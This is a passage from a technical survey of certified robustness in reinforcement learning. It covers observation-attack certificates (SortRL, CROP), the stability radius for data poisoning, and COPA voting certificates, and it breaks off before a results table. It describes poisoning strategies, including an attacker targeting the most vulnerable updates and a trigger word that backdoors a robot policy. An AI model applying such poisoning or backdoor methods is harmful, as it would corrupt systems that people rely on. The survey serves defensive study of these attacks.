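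The table compares SortRL with earlier methods on the four Atari games, using single frames of 84 by 84 pixels. It gives action certification rates, in per cent, for an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. Among the earlier methods, RADIAL trains against a bound on the worst case, and WocaR estimates the worst-case reward and trains the agent to improve it.

| Game | SA-DQN (relaxation) | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN | SortRL |
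|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100.0 | 89.49 | 59.05 | 100.0 |
| Freeway | 100.0 | 99.82 | 99.90 | 99.94 |
| BankHeist | 97.63 | 98.17 | 96.75 | 99.69 |
| RoadRunner | 60.20 | 99.42 | 98.41 | 99.98 |

These are high rates, but at 99.69% an episode of 1,000 steps still has about three uncertified actions on average.

SortRL also did well against attacks that were too large for most earlier methods. On RoadRunner, it scored 43,697 without an attack and 40,905 under an attack with a budget of 5/255, while the best other agent in that comparison scored 31,545 under attack. On Freeway, it still scored 27.2 with a budget of 20/255.

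For the video games, Nie and colleagues added two ordinary linear layers after the sorting layers so that the network could represent more complicated policies, and they used interval bounds to keep those layers robust. Theorem 2 doesn't cover ordinary layers by itself, because they can enlarge a perturbation. Yet Nie and colleagues' formula for the certification rate includes only the half-margin test, and they don't explain how this test combines with the interval bounds. This makes the SortRL rates harder to interpret.

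### A rate at one budget

The rate at 1/255 can be a poor guide to robustness at larger budgets, because it measures only how many radii exceed 1/255, not by how much. On Pong, SA-DQN has a higher rate than RADIAL-DQN, but when Nie and colleagues increased the budget to 5/255, SA-DQN's score fell to −19.75 while RADIAL-DQN still scored 21.

The results for SA-DQN on Pong, however, bound the radius of a real agent from above and below. Its radius was at least 1/255, or 0.004, in every state tested for certification. The attack at 5/255, or 0.020, made it lose nearly every point, so it must have changed some actions, and the first change in each game happened at a state the agent would have visited without the attack. The smallest radius along a typical game is therefore between 0.004 and 0.020. An attack at 3/255 did no damage, but we can't raise the lower bound without a proof at that budget.

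### Averaging over noise

Interval and linear bounds require access to the network's weights and become loose when the network is deep. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs. *CROP* applies it to Q-values. The agent makes many copies of its observation, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, averages the resulting Q-values for each action, and takes the action with the highest average.

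This averaging limits how fast the values can change. Suppose we rescale the Q-values to run from 0 to 1, and write p₁ and p₂ for the highest and second-highest averages. Under an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε, neither Φ⁻¹(p₁) nor Φ⁻¹(p₂) can change by more than ε/σ, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian function Φ used earlier. The preferred action keeps its lead until one has fallen and the other has risen by half the difference between them. Theorem 1 of *CROP* therefore gives a certified radius of

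r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

With σ = 0.1 and averages of 0.8 and 0.6, this is 0.05 × (0.842 − 0.253) = 0.029.

An agent can't compute the averages exactly, so it estimates them from samples. *CROP* uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence for each bound, the margin of error is 0.012. The first average could then be as low as 0.788 and the second as high as 0.612, and the certified radius falls to 0.026. With 100 samples, the margin is 0.12, so the two ranges overlap and there is no certificate.

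The confidence level applies to one state. If we want 95% confidence that the certificates for all 500 steps of an episode are correct, each bound must have a much smaller chance of error. In the example, this raises the allowance at 10,000 samples to 0.022 and lowers the radius to 0.023.

The radius also depends on the range of the Q-values, which is usually unknown, whereas a classifier's probabilities always lie between 0 and 1. *CROP* estimates the range from a large set of states and clips any output outside it. Clipping keeps the certificate valid even if the estimate is wrong, because the clipped values always lie in the estimated range. But a range that is too wide shrinks the radius. If the averages in the example are 8 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, raising the top of the scale to 20 lowers the radius from 0.029 to 0.014.

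The certificate also applies only to the smoothed policy. The earlier example policy takes the wrong action in strips 0.0001 wide, with centres 0.02 apart, so its radius is at most 0.01 everywhere. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 spreads each average over several strips. The strips make up only 0.5% of the space, so they barely change the averages. The smoothed policy could therefore have a large radius even though the original policy's radius is tiny.

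### The measured radii in CROP

*CROP* tests nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, CartPole and a motorway simulation. Unlike the papers on certification rates, it reports radii. It plots the certified radius at every step of an episode and calculates the share of steps whose radius is at least a chosen r.

The amount of noise an agent tolerates depends heavily on the game. On Freeway, the researchers could raise σ to 1.0, and RADIAL had the highest certified radii throughout. More noise steadily helped agents trained with a robust method, but did little for those given standard training or simple training on noise or attacks. On Pong, a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost every method, and SA-DQN with convex relaxation had the highest radii.

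More noise increases the radius by multiplying the difference in the formula by a larger σ, but it also shrinks that difference by bringing the Q-values closer together. On Pong, where a small error in the ball's position matters, the second effect soon outweighs the first.

The Pong radii rise and fall in a regular pattern as the ball moves back and forth, so the agent is more robust at some points in each exchange than at others. This pattern appears for all the methods tested on Pong, and a single average would hide it. An attacker with a limited number of opportunities could save them for the points where the radius is small, and training could focus on the same states.

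### Certified returns

*CROP* also certifies the return in three ways. Zhang and colleagues had considered certifying the return impossible for most tasks because the environment's dynamics and rewards are too complex. Two of the methods add noise to every observation in an episode and treat the entire episode as one function of the noise. If the episode has H steps and the attacker can change each observation by at most ε, the perturbations have a total ℓ2 size of at most ε√H.

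The expectation bound lowers the average return of the noisy agent by

ε√H · (√(2/π)/σ) · (highest possible return − lowest possible return)

For example, if a noisy CartPole agent scores 200 in 95% of games and 0 in the rest, its average is 190. With σ = 0.2, 200 steps and a budget of 0.01 per step, the bound subtracts 113, which leaves a guaranteed average of 77. The constant √(2/π) in the bound is twice as large as it needs to be, and halving it would raise the guaranteed average to 134. The Policy Smoothing formula gives 165 for the same agent.

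The percentile bound gives a guaranteed minimum for the median, or another chosen percentile, of the attacked games' scores. For the median, this minimum is the score at percentile Φ(−ε√H/σ) of the unattacked games, which is the 24th percentile in the example. That score is 200, so the guaranteed median is still 200. It can be higher than the guaranteed average because games that score 0 don't affect the median if they are fewer than half. By the Policy Smoothing formula, at most about 17% of the attacked games score 0 here. In the experiments, too, the percentile bound was much tighter than the expectation bound.

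The third method, CROP-LoRE, uses the per-state radii instead of treating the episode as a single function. In a deterministic environment, it works as follows.

1. Run the smoothed agent without an attack and compute the certified radius at each step. If the budget is below all of them, no action can change and the return is guaranteed.
2. At a larger budget, some steps allow more than one action. The formula for r also gives a radius for the third-best action, the fourth-best and so on, which shows which actions are possible.
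3. Follow every possible action to a new state, compute the radii there, and continue until every branch reaches the end.
4. The lowest return among all the branches is a guaranteed return for that budget.
5. Raise the budget to the next value at which a new action becomes possible, and extend the tree.

The number of branches can grow quickly. If each of 20 steps allows two actions, there may be over a million trajectories. CROP-LoRE reduces the work by storing results for repeated states and abandoning branches that can't affect the answer.

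On Freeway, larger values of σ gave better guarantees under larger attacks. On Pong, the guarantee was above zero only for small amounts of noise and a narrow range of budgets. For many budgets, the guaranteed return equalled the return under an actual attack, so that attack was the worst possible one and the worst return is known exactly. Elsewhere, agents with the same score under attack had very different guarantees.

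### Which figures are comparable

The certification rates reported by Zhang and colleagues and by Nie and colleagues can be compared because they use the same norm, budget and pixel scale, and both concern the policy the agent follows, without added noise. However, a higher rate may come from a more robust agent or from a tighter proof, and separate tests of the same method can differ widely. For SA-DQN on RoadRunner, Zhang and colleagues report 47.5% and Nie and colleagues report 60.2%.

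The radii in *CROP* differ from these rates in three respects.

| | Zhang and colleagues, Nie and colleagues | *CROP* |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
| Policy | Original network | Network averaged over noise |
| Strength of proof | Certain | Holds with a stated confidence |
| Main figure | Share of actions certified at 1/255 | Certified radius at each step |

Converting a certificate between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms loses most of the guarantee. Changing every pixel of a frame by 1/255 is a perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.33, so an ℓ2 certificate must reach 0.33 to rule out every ℓ∞ attack at 1/255. An ℓ∞ certificate at 1/255 rules out ℓ2 attacks only up to 0.004, because a larger ℓ2 attack could change a single pixel by more than 1/255.

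On Pong, the smoothing method can't realistically certify a radius of 0.33. With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence for each bound, the largest possible certified radius is about 2.25σ, even if the best action has the highest possible Q-value and every other action the lowest. For Pong, where σ = 0.03, this limit is 0.07, and a hundred times as many samples would raise it only to 0.09. On Freeway, where σ = 1.0, a radius of 0.33 is possible. A Pong agent could therefore, without contradiction, have a certification rate of 100% at 1/255 and a smoothed version whose certificates don't cover that budget.

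### Work from 2025 and 2026

Few papers report the robustness radius itself, and recent work on certificates mostly measures other quantities. In *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), the certified radius is an ℓ2 budget for a whole episode, and the average return stays above a threshold if the attack stays within that budget. Pedley and colleagues, who study networks with some connections removed, fix the budget and bound how much the action probabilities and the return can change. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* also starts from given budgets.

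*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* searches for a quantity closer in form to the robustness radius, the largest safe distance. But it measures the distance between observation models, and it counts a distance as safe if the policy's loss of value stays within a limit, even if the agent's actions change. The researchers applied the search to problems with tens of thousands of states.

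The missing figures would often be easy to report. SortRL computes the margin at every state to choose its action, and half of that margin is a lower bound on the radius. Nie and colleagues used each margin only to check whether this bound reached 1/255. They could also have reported the median bound, or the value that 95% of visited states exceed, from the same test runs.

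## The stability radius for poisoning attacks

A poisoning attacker alters the data an agent learns from, so the harm depends on how sensitive the learning algorithm is to changes in those data. Sun and colleagues measure this sensitivity with the stability radius, the smallest poisoning effort that changes the policy produced by one learning update by more than δ. They were inspired by learning theory, where a stable algorithm is one whose output changes little when its training data change slightly. In control theory, the same term means the size of the smallest change that makes a stable linear system unstable, and *Approximate Stability Radius Analysis and Design in Linear Systems* (Rai and Katewa, 2024) gives fast approximations for it.

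### One learning update

The agent learns in rounds, each with three steps.

1. The agent runs its current policy π and records a batch O of states, actions and rewards.
2. The attacker may alter the batch before the agent learns from it.
3. The learning algorithm f computes the next policy from the current policy and the batch, written π′ = f(π, O). It looks for the policy that scores highest on some objective, such as the expected return, as estimated from the batch.

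The attacker can target the states, the actions or the rewards. In a recommender system, a fake click is a false reward, a teenager's inflated age is a false state, and an extra item inserted into the recommendations is a false action.

An agent could easily notice a false record of its own actions. But the attacker can get the same result by interfering with how those actions are carried out. If the agent decides to push the cart left and the attacker changes the push to the right, the batch pairs a left push with the consequences of a right push.

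In slightly plainer notation, Definition 1 gives the stability radius of one update as

φ(f, π, O) = inf { ε : some Ď has U(D, Ď) ≤ ε and d_max(π′ ‖ π̌′) > δ }

Here D is the part of the batch that the attacker targets, Ď is the altered version, and π̌′ is the policy the agent learns from the altered batch. U measures the attacker's effort. The discrepancy d_max is the largest distance between the two policies' action distributions over all states. As with the δ-robustness radius, any distance between distributions works, and the examples below use total variation distance.

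The definition compares two possible next policies, not the old policy with the new one. An update can therefore change the policy drastically and still have a large stability radius, provided the agent would have learned nearly the same policy from altered data. An attack that stops the agent from learning anything counts as a change, even though the policy stays the same.

### Measuring the effort

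Sun and colleagues use a different formula for U for each target. For a batch of n steps, the formulas in their appendix are:

| Target | Effort U |
|---|---|
| Rewards | Euclidean size of the whole list of changes, divided by √n |
| States | Sum of the Euclidean sizes of the changes to each state, divided by √n |
| Discrete actions | Number of changed actions, divided by √n |

The division is meant to make batches of different lengths comparable, and it does so for rewards. Changing every reward by 0.1 takes an effort of 0.1 whether the batch has 80 steps or 8,000. Changing a single reward by 0.1 in a batch of 80 takes an effort of 0.011.

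For states and actions, however, the effort still grows with the batch size after dividing by √n. Shifting every state by 0.1 takes an effort of 0.89 in a batch of 80 steps and 1.79 in a batch of 320. For actions, the formula also conflicts with Sun and colleagues' example, in which an attacker with an effort of 0.1 can flip up to 10% of the actions in CartPole. In a batch of 80 steps, flipping one action already takes an effort of 1/√80 = 0.11, so this attacker couldn't flip any. If we divide by n instead, the attacker can flip up to eight actions, which is 10%. In the main text, Sun and colleagues also suggest measuring effort by the average distance between true and false states, so they probably meant to divide by n.

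The three targets have different units, so an algorithm has a separate stability radius for each, and the radii are not directly comparable. For example, a radius of 0.1 for rewards and 0.2 for states doesn't mean that rewards are easier to poison.

### An update from one sampled action

The smallest useful example is an agent with two actions and one parameter, θ. It takes action 1 with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the sigmoid of θ. At first θ is 0, so P is 0.5. The agent samples action 1 once, receives a reward of 1 and makes a policy-gradient update:

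θ′ = θ + α · reward · (slope of log P with respect to θ)

The slope is 1 − P, or 0.5. With a step size (also called the learning rate) of α = 0.1, θ′ is 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and P rises to 0.512.

For δ = 0.01, an attacker who wants to lower P must bring it below 0.502, which corresponds to θ′ = 0.010. That requires a reward of 0.20, so the attacker must alter the reward by 0.80. Raising P above 0.522 instead requires a reward of 1.80, which is also a change of about 0.80. The stability radius is therefore 0.80.

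| Step size α | P after a clean update | Stability radius for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.501 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.818 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.18 |

Up to a step size of about 1, the radius is roughly inversely proportional to α, because a change in the reward moves θ in proportion to α. The radius rises again at very large step sizes. At α = 10, a single reward makes the agent almost certain to choose action 1. The sigmoid is nearly flat there, so a change in θ has little effect. This stability is undesirable because one lucky reward has determined the agent's behaviour.

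### What the radius says about learning rates

A slow learner has a large radius in the table partly because it learns so little from each reward, so the radius alone may not be a reason to prefer small steps. At α = 0.1, a shift of 0.01 cancels 80% of what the agent learned from the update, compared with 8% at α = 1. If we set δ to 80% of the clean change in each case, the attacker has to alter the reward by about 0.80 at both step sizes.

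A slow learner also needs more updates, which gives the attacker more opportunities. Suppose the agent makes ten updates with α = 0.1 and takes action 1 every time. With clean rewards of 1, P rises to 0.610. If the attacker lowers each reward by about 0.10, P ends up 0.01 lower. Each alteration is far below the radius for a single update, so that radius doesn't limit the damage over a whole training run.

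*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives thresholds that do apply to the whole of training. The attacker wants the agent to learn a particular harmful policy and may change each reward by a limited amount. The attack is impossible if that limit is below a lower threshold and feasible if it is above an upper one. The paper also shows that, under mild conditions, an attacker who reacts to the agent's learning can succeed in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states, whereas an attacker who ignores the agent's learning needs exponentially many.

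The stability radius also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the task gives a reward of 10 instead of 1 and the step size is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the agent learns exactly the same policy, but the stability radius rises from 0.80 to 8.0. Comparing the stability radii of two algorithms is fair only if they use the same reward scale.

Some algorithms limit the change in the policy itself. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine et al., 2015) describes an update that keeps the KL divergence between the old and new policies below a fixed limit at every state. If the limit is 0.01, any new policy is within a total variation distance of 0.071 of the old one, by Pinsker's inequality. The clean and poisoned policies are then at most 0.142 apart, whatever the attacker does to the data, so the stability radius is infinite for any δ of 0.142 or more. The practical version of the algorithm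 limits only the average divergence over the states visited, which does not give this guarantee.

### The largest discrepancy over all states

An agent that stores a separate parameter for each state changes its policy only at the states in the batch. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so a false reward in one state can change the agent's behaviour in a state it has never visited.

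Suppose the agent observes a position x and takes action 1 with probability equal to the sigmoid of θx. As before, θ starts at 0 and α is 0.1, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for action 1 at x = 1. If x = 1 is the only possible state, the radius is 0.80. But if x = 10 is also possible, any change in θ has ten times the effect on the sigmoid's input there, and the radius drops to 0.085.

With no limit on x, the radius can even be 0. If the clean reward is 0, the clean update leaves θ at 0 and P at 0.5 in every state. A false reward of 0.001 raises θ by only 0.00005, but at x = 1,000 that raises P to 0.5125. Any smaller positive reward would do the same at a state with a larger x. This matters only if the agent could reach such a state.

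Definition 1 uses the maximum discrepancy over all states, but Sun and colleagues' algorithm averages the discrepancy over the states in the batch to avoid searching for the worst one. This average can't exceed the maximum, so if an effort of ε produces an average discrepancy above δ, the stability radius is at most ε. A low average doesn't prove that the radius is larger than ε, since the policy may have changed more at some states or a better attack may exist.

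### The radius of a whole algorithm

The one-update radius depends on the current policy and the batch as well as on the algorithm. Definition 3 removes this dependence by taking the minimum:

φ(f, M) = min { φ(f, π, O) : π in Π, O drawn from M }

M is the decision process and Π is the set of all policies the agent could have. An on-policy algorithm learns only from its own current behaviour, so π generates the batch, whereas an off-policy algorithm can learn from data from a different policy.

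In the one-parameter example, this minimum is above zero. Changing the reward by c changes θ′ by at most αc, because the slope of log P is never more than 1. The slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, so P changes by at most αc/4. To change P by more than δ, the attacker must change the reward by more than 4δ/α, which is 0.4 for δ = 0.01 and α = 0.1. This bound holds for every starting value of θ and every reward. If the sampled action always gives a reward of 1, the minimum is about 0.66.

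Several common kinds of agent don't have this protection. One example is an agent that estimates the value of each action and always takes the one with the highest estimate. Its estimate for action 1 is 0.5. It tries action 2, receives a reward of 1, and moves its estimate for that action a tenth of the way towards the reward. If the estimate was 0.45, it becomes 0.505, and the agent switches to action 2. Lowering the reward by slightly more than 0.05 prevents the switch, so the radius is 0.05. If the estimate started at 0.445, the radius would be 0.005. We can choose starting estimates that put the two actions as close to a tie as we like, so the minimum radius over all policies is 0.

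An algorithm that switches directly to the best policy for each batch has the same problem. When two very different policies score almost equally well on the batch, a tiny change to the data can change which one the algorithm picks.

Continuous actions can bring the minimum to 0 even when the algorithm takes small steps. Suppose the earlier agent, which draws its force from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 newtons, learns the mean with α = 0.1. For δ = 0.1, the attacker again has to shift the mean by 0.126 newtons. If the sampled force was 1 newton above the mean, this requires changing the reward by 0.31. If it was 10 newtons above the mean, a change of 0.031 is enough, because the same change in reward shifts the mean further when the action is less likely. A force 20 standard deviations from the mean will practically never occur, but Definition 3 includes every possible batch,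 however unlikely.

When the attacker's options are discrete, the radius can't be smaller than the effort needed for the smallest alteration. If we divide effort by the batch length n, flipping one action in a batch of 80 takes an effort of 1/80, so the radius for poisoned actions is at least 0.0125 for batches of that length. The radius is infinite for an algorithm with a step size of 0, because it ignores its data.

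As with the robustness radius, a low quantile over real training runs would be more informative than the minimum, because it would exclude policies the agent never has and batches it never draws.

### How much reward one poisoned update can cost

Proposition 2 uses advantages to link the stability radius to reward. The advantage A(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, minus the expected return from that state under the policy's usual mix of actions. A negative advantage means the action is worse than the policy's average.

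Suppose an update has a δ-stability radius of ε, measured with total variation distance. Any poisoning effort smaller than ε then lowers the expected return of the next policy by at most

4δ²γ · max |A| / (1 − γ)² + 2δ · Σ g(s) · max |A(s, a)|

All advantages are for the clean next policy π′. The first maximum is over all states and actions, and the second is over only the actions in state s. The discounted number of times π′ visits s is g(s). Over all states, g(s) sums to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99.

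The proof has three steps.

1. As in the earlier bound from Q-values, the difference in return is the sum of the advantages of the poisoned policy's actions in the states it visits.
2. The proof replaces the states the poisoned policy visits with those the clean policy visits. Theorem 1 of Schulman and colleagues limits the error to the first term. This term contains δ² because two small effects multiply. The poisoned policy reaches different states with a probability roughly proportional to δ, and its average advantage in those states also differs from zero by an amount proportional to δ.
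3. In the states the clean policy visits, the clean policy's own average advantage is zero by definition. A shift of δ in the action probabilities can lower this average by at most 2δ times the largest advantage in that state. Adding this up over all visits gives the second term.

The paper's main text mentions only the δ² term. The table shows both terms for γ = 0.99 and advantages of at most 1.

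| δ | Term in δ² | Term in δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.96 | 2 |
| 0.005 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

When δ is below about 0.005, the omitted term is the larger one, and it becomes more important as δ shrinks. Without it, the bound fails in a simple task where one action gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and neither affects the next state. The clean policy always takes the first action, for a return of 100. If poisoning makes the agent take the second with probability 0.0001, the return falls by 0.01, which is 25 times the δ² term but still within the full bound.

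The δ² term, by contrast, isn't always needed, because the bound from Q-values also applies to a clean and a poisoned policy. With advantages of at most 1, the Q-values in a state differ by at most 2, so the loss at δ = 0.01 is at most 2, compared with the bound of 5.96 from Proposition 2.

Proposition 2 gives a tighter bound than the Q-value bound when large advantages are rare in the states the clean policy visits. Suppose the largest advantage in each of those states averages 0.05, although it reaches 1 elsewhere. At δ = 0.001, Proposition 2 limits the loss to 0.05, while the Q-value bound gives 0.2 if the Q-values in some state differ by 2. The states the clean policy visits are also easier to sample than those a poisoned policy would visit.

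Bounds of this kind weaken quickly as γ approaches 1. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) uses one to calculate how far Schulman and colleagues' method lets an update move the policy. The limit is a total variation distance of (1 − γ)/(8γ), which is 0.0013 at γ = 0.99 and 0 at γ = 1.

The guarantee in Proposition 2 also covers only the policy immediately after the update. The agent collects its next batch with that policy, so one poisoned update can affect later data even if the attacker never intervenes again.

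### Finding the updates most open to poisoning

In their experiments, Sun and colleagues fixed the attacker's effort and estimated how much it would change the next policy at each update, rather than computing stability radii. The attacker could poison only a limited number of updates and chose those with the largest estimated change. This choice assumes that a larger change in the policy tends to reduce the reward more, which is plausible if the largest advantage stays fairly steady during training.

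They tested the method on four algorithms that train a policy network directly: vanilla policy gradient, A2C, ACKTR and PPO. The five simulated tasks were CartPole, LunarLander and three in which a robot learns to hop, walk or run. They averaged all results over ten random seeds. For comparison, they also trained agents without poisoning, with random changes to the rewards, and with the same kind of attack at randomly chosen updates.

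Both versions of the attack reduced the reward more than random changes did. Choosing the updates by estimated policy change worked better than choosing them at random in almost all cases. This comparison is the most direct evidence that some updates are more vulnerable than others and that an attacker can identify them during training. It doesn't show which of the four algorithms has the largest stability radius, because the outcome measured was reward and the attacks may not have been the strongest possible.

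Random poisoning sometimes helped the agent. The stability radius counts any large change in the policy, whether it helps or harms the agent. In the one-parameter example, raising the reward to slightly more than 1.80 is enough to change the policy by more than δ, but it makes the agent learn the rewarded action faster.

The attacker didn't need to know how the environment worked. An attacker who also couldn't observe the agent's policy, and had to imitate it using the same data, still lowered the reward, but by less. In the test that allowed it, the option to switch between poisoning states, actions and rewards made the attack considerably stronger. An agent that is well protected against false rewards may therefore still be vulnerable.

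In separate tests on CartPole and LunarLander, the attacker tried to teach the agent to always go right, and succeeded with each of the three targets. A method adapted from attacks on deep Q-networks, which pushes an observation just across a decision boundary, mostly failed, even with much more effort. Against a stochastic policy, this might raise the probability of the target action only to 0.51, so the agent would still choose another action 49% of the time.

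*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* later also found that an attacker can make agents learn poor policies by altering the rewards at a small fraction of training steps, without knowing the learning algorithm or the environment.

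## How the robustness radius and the stability radius relate

Both radii measure the smallest change to an input that moves an output by more than a tolerance. If F is the rule that turns an input z into an output, each radius has the form

inf { ε : some ž has size(z, ž) ≤ ε and d(F(z), F(ž)) > δ }

For the robustness radius, z is an observation, F is the policy, and the output is an action or a list of action probabilities. For the stability radius, z is the training data, F is one learning update, and the output is a whole policy.

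Because the two radii have the same form, one argument can sometimes cover both kinds of attack. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) applies such an argument to classifiers. In many spaces with n independent dimensions, most points lie close to any set that holds a fixed share of the probability. So if a classifier mislabels 1% of inputs, an attacker can turn most other inputs into mislabelled ones by changing about √n of their n parts. A training set of m independent examples is also a point in such a space, where distance is the number of replaced examples. By replacing about √m examples with other correctly labelled ones, an attacker can make an unlikely failure on a chosen test input almost certain. For 10,000 examples, this is about 100 replacements, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The argument doesn't carry over directly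 to agents, because successive states in an episode are not independent.

### The differences

| | Robustness radius | Stability radius |
|---|---|---|
| Describes | A trained policy | A learning update, or a whole algorithm |
| What the attacker alters | One observation at test time | The recorded states, actions or rewards |
| Effort | Norm of the change to that observation | Total change to the batch, adjusted for its length |
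| Where the outputs are compared | The attacked state | The state where the two policies differ most |
| Duration of the harm | The policy is normal again once the attack stops, but the agent may be in a worse state | Until later training corrects the policy |

As the fourth row shows, the stability radius covers every state, so its natural counterpart is the robustness radius of a whole policy. The counterpart of the robustness radius at one state is the effort needed to change the agent's behaviour in one chosen state by poisoning its training data.

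The third row also does not show a difference in what the attacker can do. A budget for a whole batch lets the attacker concentrate on the most useful records, whereas a limit on each record does not. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises the "rigid local constraints" of earlier poisoning attacks as seriously inefficient.

The sizes of the two radii are not comparable because their units differ. The greedy policy in the running example has an ℓ2 robustness radius of 0.169 at one state, a number that combines radians and metres. The one-parameter learner has a stability radius of 0.80, which is in units of reward and depends on the reward scale.

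The problem remains even if the poisoning attacker alters states, which have the same units as observations, because Sun and colleagues add up the changes over a whole batch. Neither radius shows which attack is easier, since one requires access to a sensor and the other to the training data.

### Neither radius bounds the other

A large stability radius doesn't imply a large robustness radius. A learning algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same policy has an infinite stability radius, because poisoning can't change the result. But that policy could be the one with the wrong action in thin strips 0.02 apart, which has a robustness radius of at most 0.01 in every state.

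A large robustness radius does not guarantee a large stability radius either. Suppose an algorithm chooses between two policies, "always push left" and "always push right", by comparing the average rewards of left and right pushes in a batch of data. Both policies ignore the observation, so whichever one it chooses has an infinite robustness radius. If left pushes earned 0.50 on average and right pushes earned 0.51, the algorithm chooses right. An attacker can make it choose left by raising every left-push reward by slightly more than 0.005 and lowering every right-push reward by the same amount. The total variation distance between the two policies is 1, so the stability radius is 0.005 for every δ below 1. With averages of 0.5000 and 0.5001, it would be 0.00005.

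This switch may do little harm. If the averages are accurate, an agent that always pushes left loses 0.01 of reward per step, which lowers its return from 51 to 50 at γ = 0.99.

### Both attacks at once

An attacker might poison the training data and later falsify an observation. The two radii together limit the combined effect because total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two distributions is at most the sum of their distances to any third distribution.

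Let π be the policy the agent would learn from clean data and π̌ the one it learns from poisoned data. The true state is s and the false observation is š. Suppose the poisoning effort is below the δp-stability radius, so that π and π̌ differ by at most δp in every state. Suppose also that the change to the observation is below the δe-robustness radius of π at s. Then:

1. The false observation moves the clean policy's action probabilities from π(·|s) to π(·|š), a distance of at most δe.
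2. The poisoning moves them from π(·|š) to π̌(·|š), a distance of at most δp.
3. The action probabilities under both attacks are therefore within δp + δe of the probabilities without any attack.

Suppose the clean agent takes action 1 with probability 0.70, the false observation can lower this to 0.60, and poisoning can change any probability by up to 0.05. Under both attacks together, the probability is at least 0.55.

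The poisoned policy's own response to the false observation can be larger. Poisoning might raise the probability of action 1 at s from 0.70 to 0.75 and lower it at š from 0.60 to 0.55. The false observation then changes the probability by 0.20, which is δe + 2δp. In general, the distance between π̌(·|s) and π̌(·|š) is at most δp + δe + δp, by the triangle inequality through π(·|s) and π(·|š). The clean policy's δe-robustness radius is therefore a lower bound on the poisoned policy's radius at tolerance δe + 2δp.

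If the robustness condition holds in every state, the attacked agent behaves like a policy within δp + δe of the clean one everywhere. The earlier bounds on lost reward then apply with this sum in place of δ. In the pole-balancing example, one wrong push reduces the reward by at most 0.5. If this limit holds in the states the agent reaches under attack, setting δp and δe both to 0.01 limits the combined loss from the two attacks to 1.

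Step 2 uses the effect of the poisoning at the false observation, not at the true state, so δp has to cover all states, including those that rarely or never occur in ordinary use. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) describes a robot that follows written prompts and was trained on data that included three poisoned episodes with a trigger word in the prompt. Its success rate fell to 0% whenever the prompt contained the trigger, even in positions where the word had never appeared during training. On ordinary prompts it stayed at about 50%, the same as without poisoning. The robot didn't learn by reinforcement learning, but any policy could show the same difference between ordinary and triggered inputs. The maximum policy change over all inputs includes the effect of this attack, which an average over ordinary inputs would have missed.

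### Limits of the combined bound

Like the guarantee in Proposition 2, the bound covers only one learning update, and later updates can enlarge the difference between the clean and poisoned policies. If each later update multiplies this difference by 1.5, an initial difference of 0.01 grows to 0.38 after nine more updates. The stability radius does not measure this multiplier, because it compares two updates that start from the same policy.

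The bound also fails if we measure distances with KL divergence, which doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose the probability of action 1 falls from 0.7 to 0.6 because of a false observation and from 0.6 to 0.5 because of poisoning. The KL divergences are 0.022 and 0.020, which add up to 0.042, but the divergence from the first distribution to the last is 0.082, almost twice that sum. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in probability, so two equal steps in the same direction have about four times the divergence of one. If we first use Pinsker's inequality to convert the two divergences to limits on total variation distance, we get 0.104 and 0.100, and their sum is just above the true total variation distance of 0.2.

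### Poisoning that changes one action

Offline reinforcement learning avoids the problem of repeated updates. The agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, or trajectories, and collects no data of its own. We can therefore treat training as a single step from data to policy, and ask how many trajectories an attacker must poison to change the agent's action in one test state. The attacker alters the training data, as with the stability radius, but we measure the effect on the action in a single state, as with the robustness radius.

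*COPA* (Wu et al., 2022) was the first method to give a computable guarantee of this kind. The attacker may add or remove a trajectory, which counts as one change, or replace one, which counts as two. The simplest version has three steps.

1. Divide the trajectories into, say, 50 parts, using a rule that assigns each trajectory according to its own content alone. Adding or removing one trajectory then affects only one part.
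2. Train a separate policy on each part.
3. In each test state, let the 50 policies vote, and take the action with the most votes.

Each change to the data can alter at most one vote. If 35 policies vote to brake and 15 to accelerate, nine changes can at worst make the vote 26 to 24, so the agent still brakes. Ten changes can produce a tie, which a fixed rule breaks. The threshold in this state, the largest number of changes that cannot alter the action, is therefore ten if the rule selects braking and nine otherwise.

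This threshold is the best possible without further knowledge of the learning algorithm. The true threshold for a particular algorithm may be much higher, since one bad trajectory among thousands often won't change a policy's vote.

A state's threshold and its robustness radius are as independent as the two original radii. If all 50 policies learn the same decision boundary, the threshold is at least 24 even on the boundary, where the robustness radius is 0. If 26 policies always push right and 24 always push left, the robustness radius is infinite but the threshold is at most 1.

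### Results for COPA

Wu and colleagues tested the method on Freeway, Breakout (a game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks) and a simulated motorway. The table gives their results for policies trained as deep Q-networks that vote in each state separately. The last two columns compare a single policy trained on all the data with the vote of 50 policies when none of the data is poisoned.

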